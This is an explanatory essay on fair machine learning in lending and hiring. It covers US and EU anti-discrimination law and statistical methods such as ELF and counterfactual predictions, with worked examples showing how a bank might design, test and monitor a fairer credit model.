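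The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit was still pending in early October, when the attorney general was preparing for a public hearing on detailed rules. The new act omits both provisions that the Justice Department attacked, so the court may never decide whether they were constitutional. The old law remains a political target. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July that singled it out two months after legislators voted to replace it.

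### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Four years before it joined xAI's case, the Justice Department had required Meta to even out who saw its housing adverts. Federal policy changed in between. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department followed in June 2026 with an opinion on employment guidelines.

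The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate-impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued in 2026 that cases without proof of intent go beyond its powers and in effect make companies take race into account. The Justice Department made the same argument against Colorado.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it applies to housing, provided the plaintiff can show that the policy caused the disparity. People can still bring their own claims, and some states are keeping or strengthening their laws. Mills reports that Connecticut, for example, has made explicit that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by citing its use of an automated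 system. But a rejected applicant usually knows much less about a company's model than a regulator could find out, and may not suspect that it treats groups differently.

The retreat also makes a correction harder to justify. Under *Ricci*, an employer may take race into account if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, so the justification weakens as that liability becomes less likely. Xiang's warning therefore looks more realistic now than when the housing department dropped its proposal, because companies face less risk from a biased model and more from using race to correct it.

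### Positive action in the European Union

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the institution cannot justify the rule. The EU also expressly permits positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. Member states may allow such measures but generally don't have to, and some exclude private companies from using them.

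The EU's Court of Justice accepts outreach and training fairly readily but is strict about preferences in selection. Weerts and colleagues trace its position through cases about women's employment:

| Case | Policy | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Equally qualified women automatically get the job where women are under-represented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
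| *Badeck* (2000) | Minimum shares of women, based on their share of graduates, with individual assessment | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the job over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

A preference can therefore only break a tie, must allow exceptions, and must be proportionate to how under-represented the group is. If the same tests applied to lending, the example bank's demographic parity rule would pass the tie-break test, because nobody in group B loses to a weaker applicant. But it would fail the exceptions test, because the preference is automatic, as it was in *Kalanke*. The bank would need someone with the authority to review the 20 people in group B and sometimes decide in their favor.

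Candidates rarely have identical scores. If a woman scores 0.90 and a man 0.92, a court would have to decide whether they are equally qualified. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat scores within a set margin of each other, such as 0.05, as equal and apply the preference only in those cases. That would rule out the much larger adjustments that demographic parity can require when groups differ a lot.

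Many fairness methods would fail these tests, but Weerts and colleagues argue that courts should not apply the tests to every method. Calling a correction positive action assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral, an assumption they reject at each stage. The data may record recruiters' prejudice instead of applicants' ability. The model may predict less accurately for a minority. The decision rule always reflects a choice about whose interests matter, as when Austria's employment service gave less help to the jobseekers with the worst prospects and described its system as objective.

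On this view, correcting mismeasurement is a way to avoid discriminating. If a recruiter breaks the law by underrating women, using a model that copies the recruiter's ratings is also unlawful, and correcting the error gives women no preference. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of Breeze, a dating app whose algorithm recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often. When Breeze asked whether adjusting the algorithm would be preferential treatment, the institute said it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to act.

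The institute's position is encouraging for developers, but its judgments are not binding, and the Court of Justice has not yet accepted the general argument. The argument also requires evidence of what caused a gap. If mismeasurement explains only part of the gap, demographic parity can overcorrect, and the extra correction may count as positive action. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer remedies that address the error itself, such as predicting a different outcome or collecting better data.

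An adjustment that improves accuracy can still be illegal if it uses a protected characteristic directly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not use gender to set premiums, even though gender helped predict life expectancy and driving risk. So a company might be allowed to replace a biased target that its model was trained to predict, but not to add a fixed number of points to women's scores.

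The Court's rulings therefore leave little room for using automatic preferences to change unequal conditions, even if that is one of the law's aims, as Wachter and colleagues believe. Weerts and colleagues would instead require institutions to actively prevent discrimination. A company would have to justify its choice of target, check whether its model is less accurate for some groups, and defend its decision rule. Many companies now see looking for bias as a legal risk, but under this duty they would run a legal risk if they never looked.

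## How to design a system that may compensate

A bank that may lawfully lend more to group A still has to decide whether it should, and how. It has to find out why the groups differ, estimate how a loan or a refusal affects an applicant, choose an objective, decide what help to offer with the loan, and test the system on a small scale before relying on it. Each step depends on the one before. The result may be a lower cut-off for group A, but that is often not the best option.

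### Find the cause of the gap

A gap can arise from mismeasurement or real differences between the groups, but also because lenders know less about one group. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. On a standard measure of accuracy, credit scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

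Imprecise scores can shut out good borrowers even if the scores are right on average. Suppose 40 people in a group have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 50% chance, but their records look identical. The model gives all of them 66%, so a bank that requires 70% refuses everyone. If the bank lowers its cut-off to 65%, it lends to all 100, including the 60 risky ones. With better data, the bank could tell the two kinds of borrower apart and lend only to the 40 safer ones.

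Training a separate model for each group hardly helped, because the main problem was short or sparse credit histories. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. One source of better data is cash flow, the money going in and out of a bank account. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab, found that machine learning and cash-flow data could widen access to credit without increasing lenders' default risk. The models also approved fewer people who went on to default, especially among those on low to moderate incomes. But the study followed borrowers for only 12 months and had limited data on people with little credit history, who may have the most to gain.

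The main danger at this stage is to find one cause and assume it explains the whole gap.

### Estimate the effect of a yes and a no

A loan's effect on someone is the difference between how they fare with it and how they would have fared without it. Lenders can measure this by approving some applicants at random, as in the South African and Kenyan trials. Where that isn't possible, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) shows how to combine past data with a model of the proposed policy to estimate, before launch, who would gain and who would lose.

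Ordinary lending records can't show whether refusing an applicant was a mistake, because a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. Blattner and Nelson partly solved this problem by checking whether refused mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how misleading the missing outcomes can be. The unconstrained bank in the first example lent to 61% of the people in group A who would have repaid, and 75% of those in group B. But its records identify repayers only among the people it lent to, so a calculation from those records would give 100% for both groups. The bank would appear to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, whatever cut-offs it used.

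Their method uses another model to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid. These predictions contain errors too. If the bank wants to know how the groups differ in their share of people able to repay, then

measured gap = true gap + (*r*_A *e*_A − *r*_B *e*_B)

where *r* is the share of a group that the bank refuses and *e* is the average error in the predictions for those people. If the bank refuses 70% of group A and underestimates their repayment rate by ten percentage points, the measured gap is off by seven points even when the predictions for group B are right.

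To keep the true gap within a limit, the method keeps both the measured gap and a cautious estimate of the error within half that limit. The limits are stricter for equal opportunity. The method estimates the error from past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble the people the bank now refuses. This works only if the bank has sometimes lent to such people, so the method encourages the bank to accept some uncertain applicants.

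In a lending simulation, three other methods measured fairness only among accepted applicants. Under these methods, the share of people who would repay a loan and were given one differed between groups by 30 to 41 percentage points, similar to the gap when the bank only maximised profit. The new method cut the gap to 3 points. A bank that started with 1,000 units of money ended with 1,246 under this method and about 1,625 when it ignored fairness. In a simulation of school admissions, no method got the gap below the target of 5 points.

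If a bank lends to applicants it is uncertain about to learn whether they would repay, some will default, which harms them as well as the bank. Even when the bank learns who would have repaid, it still doesn't know whether a loan would have made them better off.

### Choose an objective

The bank could aim for equal selection rates, set a minimum for every group, or limit the harm its decisions do later. The earlier example, in which a bank gained $100 on a repaid loan and lost $400 on a default, shows how much this choice matters.

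| Rule | Loans per 100 in A | Loans per 100 in B | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 90 | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity, if A is below a fifth of applicants | 90 | 90 | −2.25 |
| At least 40% of each group | 40 | 90 | +14.25 |
| At least 70% of each group | 70 | 90 | +9.75 |
| A must do no worse than with no rule | 20 | 90 | +10.5 |

A minimum gives the bank no reason to level down, because cutting loans to group B would not help it comply. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls such a rule a "minimum rate constraint" and tests it on the same income data as before. As the minimum rose, women's rate of favourable predictions climbed until it matched men's, and then both rose together. For the same degree of equality, the minimum typically reduced accuracy more than parity did, because the model could no longer limit the loss by lowering men's rate to close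 the gap.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) proposed minimum selection rates and minimum accuracy for every group. One reason was that when one group is harder to predict, a model may be able to equalise accuracy only by becoming useless. Developers can now apply such rules with standard software. The toolkit described in *OxonFair* (2024), for instance, can require a medical model to detect at least 70% of true cases in every group.

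Someone has to choose the minimum, and in lending a high one does harm. In the example, a minimum of 70% leaves group A worse off than having no rule. In cancer screening, setting the minimum too high mostly leads to extra scans, so the risk is smaller.

Using the 2003 credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues compared parity, which narrows the gap between groups, with a rule that improves the position of whichever group is worse off. The second rule lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants almost unchanged. The bank also did better under this rule once people's scores had responded to its decisions. Under parity, the bank also raised the cut-off for white applicants, at one setting from about 600 to 700, and it would have done best with no fairness rule. These runs assumed that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points,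 which strengthens the case for lending.

If a rule only forbids harm, the bank can obey it by changing nothing, as the last row of the table shows. For lending, the best choice is probably to combine a modest minimum with a limit on harm, so that the bank has to lend more but stops before the loans start to hurt people.

### How ELF certifies a limit on harm

Liu and colleagues assumed they knew how a loan changes a borrower's score. Real banks usually don't know this, but they may have records of what happened after past decisions. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness) that uses such records.

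The bank chooses an outcome, such as applicants' savings rate two years later, and a minimum average for group A. It also sets the risk of a wrong answer it will accept, for example 10%. ELF divides the records into two parts, trains a candidate model on one, and checks it on the other.

The records come from the old model's decisions, so ELF has to work out what would have happened under the new one. It multiplies each past outcome by

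new model's chance of making that decision ÷ old model's chance of making it

Suppose the old model approved a random 20% of applicants in a certain band, and the new one would approve 80%. Outcomes for people who got loans then get a weight of 4 (80/20), and outcomes for people who were refused get a weight of 1/4 (20/80). If a loan raised scores by 18.75 points on average and a refusal left them unchanged, the new model's estimated average gain is 0.2 × 4 × 18.75 = 15 points, compared with 3.75 under the old model.

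That estimate could be too high by chance, so ELF subtracts a margin:

lower bound = estimated average − *t* × *s* / √*m*

Here *m* is the number of people in the check, *s* is the standard deviation of their weighted outcomes, and *t* is about 1.3 for 90% confidence. If a repayment adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150, the margin is about 23 points with 100 people. The lower bound is then below zero, and ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 1,000 people, the margin shrinks to about 7 points and the lower bound rises to about 8. This is higher than the old model's 3.75, so ELF returns the new model.

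ELF also returns no solution when the bank's requirements conflict, or when decisions affect the outcome too little to detect. This result means only that the bank can't rule out harm with enough confidence, not that the candidate model is harmful.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. A decision must have the same effect whichever model makes it. Conditions must not have changed since the bank collected its data, which is a strong assumption when an outcome takes years to appear. The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A bank with a strict cut-off never lent to anyone below it, so ELF cannot certify lending to those people until the bank has approved some of them at random.

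Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young Americans leaving foster care. The model had to predict who would find a full-time job without leaving either Black or white youths worse off than under an existing model. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. Methods that enforced standard rules such as demographic parity always broke it for Black youths. With 1,000 records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank as the data grew. With about 4,100 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

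However, the researchers invented the later outcome, using a formula based mostly on the model's own prediction, with some random variation. The test therefore shows that the statistical check works, not that ELF has helped anyone leaving care.

### Separating equal treatment from repair

ELF checks a group's average outcome, whereas *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (Wang, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) adjusts the decision for each applicant. In its simulated university, the admissions committee prefers men to women with the same test score. Women also score lower because they have had less test preparation. A model trained on 5,000 past decisions gives a woman with a score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score an 84% chance.

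To remove the committee's preference, the method averages the two predictions, weighted by the numbers of women and men. Both applicants then have a chance of about 76% (the paper gives 77%). Wang and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean the same chance for the same score, not equal true positive rates.

What they call affirmative action also corrects for the missing preparation. The method estimates what each applicant would have scored as a member of the other sex:

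adjusted score = other sex's average + (own score − own sex's average)

It then averages the predictions for the actual and adjusted scores, which makes the woman's chance 78% and the man's 76%. When sex affects scores, no decision can both give people with equal scores equal chances and remove the effect of unequal preparation, because removing that effect means treating people with equal scores differently.

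The corrections depend on a causal model that the developer has to supply. In this one, sex affects scores, both affect admission, and no hidden factor distorts the estimates. The adjustment formula also assumes that sex changes everyone's score by the same number of points. If some women scored lower for a reason other than lack of preparation, the method would still add points to their scores as if lack of preparation were the cause.

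On real income data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.6% to 77.4% for equal treatment and 77.1% for affirmative action. Both versions still imitate past decisions as closely as they can. A university with suitable data could predict first-year grades instead, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

### Investing over several rounds

A design that looks expensive in the first year may pay for itself later. Jabbari and Wang define the "price of fairness" as the share of profit an institution gives up:

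price = 1 − (best profit under the rule ÷ best profit without it)

Demographic parity reduced the first example bank's profit from $16,000 to $14,000, a 12.5% reduction. The reduction can approach 100% in a single round under Jabbari and Wang's own limit on the gap between mean scores.

One proposal for lending over many rounds is to lend to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, even if the bank loses money at first. Suppose a bank gains $100 when a loan is repaid and loses $400 when it isn't. On a first loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying, it expects to lose $25. If repaying raises that person's chance to 90%, a second loan earns the bank $50 on average. Three quarters of such borrowers repay the first loan and get a second, so second loans earn $37.50 per original borrower, and the bank is $12.50 ahead on average after both rounds. Meanwhile, borrowers in both groups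 move towards the maximum score, and the gap between the groups closes.

Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. This policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more in total than a bank that maximised each round's profit. It also earned more than two policies that limited the gap directly.

Their proofs require strong assumptions. In one version, borrowers rarely default, and each repayment cuts their chance of defaulting next time by at least two thirds, so a group in which a quarter default would not qualify. Another version assumes that repayment raises scores enough for everyone to gain on average, which excludes the borrowers Liu and colleagues were worried about. The bank also has to survive the early losses and keep its customers long enough to benefit.

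### Add support for the people selected

An investment policy still refuses people whom a loan would probably hurt. To lend to them safely, someone has to improve their chance of repaying, for example with a grant towards the down payment, a smaller loan or help after a job loss. In Zhang and colleagues' model, such help always raised the share of qualified people, whereas loosening the acceptance criteria could lower it.

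Extra support may not help the people who receive it, as happened with intensive help for hospital patients in Camden. A lender can test whether its support works by giving it to a random half of its marginal borrowers and comparing the two halves' default rates. Choosing recipients by savings or debts instead of race reduces the legal risk.

### Test, monitor and decide when to stop

A model that is fair on its training data may not stay fair, because its decisions change the people it is later applied to. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* cites a 2022 result by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso showing this for fairness rules that depend on outcomes. Gohar and colleagues write that developers can adapt the model to new conditions, if they know what those will be, or train it to stay fair under a range of possible changes.

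ELF belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms, and researchers have extended some of these to populations whose make-up changes. But according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify only a model it produces itself. A bank that buys its scoring model therefore needs another way to test it.

Amsterdam's pilot showed why live testing matters, because the model had passed tests on older data but its bias reversed in live use. An institution should decide before the trial what result would make it stop, while it has less money and reputation invested in continuing. It also needs to keep track of the people it refused and those who stopped applying, or its figures will look better than they should.

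The main weakness of a small trial is that some harm appears late. A six-month trial of British payday loans, for example, would have ended before the loans made borrowers fall behind on their other debts.

### The same applicants, two designs

A bank that gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default needs a 70% chance of repayment to break even. Group A has many applicants in the middle band, where the model predicts a 60% chance of repayment. The bank doesn't know whether this prediction is accurate, so it checks by lending to some applicants in that band at random, whatever their group.

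At the bank's break-even rate, 15 of the first 50 borrowers from group A would default. The bank decides in advance to stop lending to the band if at least 15 do. If their true chance of repaying is 60%, this rule stops the trial about 95% of the time. If it is 90%, the rule almost never does. These are the two cases, using Liu and colleagues' score changes:

| | Mismeasurement | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
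| True chance of repaying | 90% | 60% |
| Expected defaults among the first 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Bank's expected profit per loan | +$200 | −$100 |
| Borrower's expected score change | +52.5 | −15 |
| Recommended design | Better data, same cut-off for everyone | Same cut-off, with support before lending |

If the gap comes from mismeasurement, borrowers from group B in the same band repay 60% of the time, as predicted, while those from group A repay 90%. The bank should look for information missing from group A's records, such as rent payments, and retrain the model with that information for all applicants. People in group A then qualify at the ordinary 70% cut-off without preference or special support, and the bank makes money.

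If the gap is real, a lower cut-off would cost the bank $100 per loan and lower the borrowers' scores by an average of 15 points. Suppose instead that the bank spent $150 per borrower on support that raised the chance of repayment to 75%. The bank would earn an average of $50 per loan before paying for the support, so its net cost would still be $100. But the borrowers' scores would rise by an average of 18.75 points, which is the kind of benefit the lower cut-off was meant to provide. If no affordable support works that well, the bank should not make these loans, and the help should come from elsewhere.

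A repayment rate of 75% without support would be harder to interpret. Everyone in the band might have a 75% chance of repaying, or half might have a 90% chance and half 60%. Lending to all of them would be profitable either way, but in the mixed case the half with a 60% chance would lose points on average. The bank would need better data to tell the two groups apart before it expanded the programme.

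### Who decides what is good for people

The strongest objection to this approach is that someone has to define what is good for applicants and then predict it. Credit scores are convenient because lenders already record them, but they measure how lenders see a person rather than how well that person lives. The South African loans helped people stay employed and avoid hunger, but may also have increased their stress. A bank's judgment of such loans would depend on which of these effects it counted.

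People also value the same decision differently. A loan with a 60% chance of being repaid might be a bad idea for someone buying furniture, but worth the risk for someone who needs a car repaired to keep a job. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* criticises fairness methods for assuming that everyone values a decision equally, and an outcome-based design can repeat that mistake. A bank can also use such a design as a respectable excuse for refusing people it finds unprofitable. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use ELF to enforce bias.

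Parity also involves a value judgement, because it treats every loan as equally valuable. An institution that doesn't consider outcomes can't tell when its help does harm. Institutions can make these judgements less arbitrary by involving the people affected in choosing which outcomes to measure, measuring more than one, and using forecasts to prevent serious harm instead of ranking everyone by expected benefit.

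The objection still holds when the evidence of harm is weak and the risk falls mainly on the borrower. In that case, an applicant who knows the odds has a better claim to decide than the bank does. That claim is weaker for loans like the British ones, because most of those borrowers could hardly have known about the risk when they applied.
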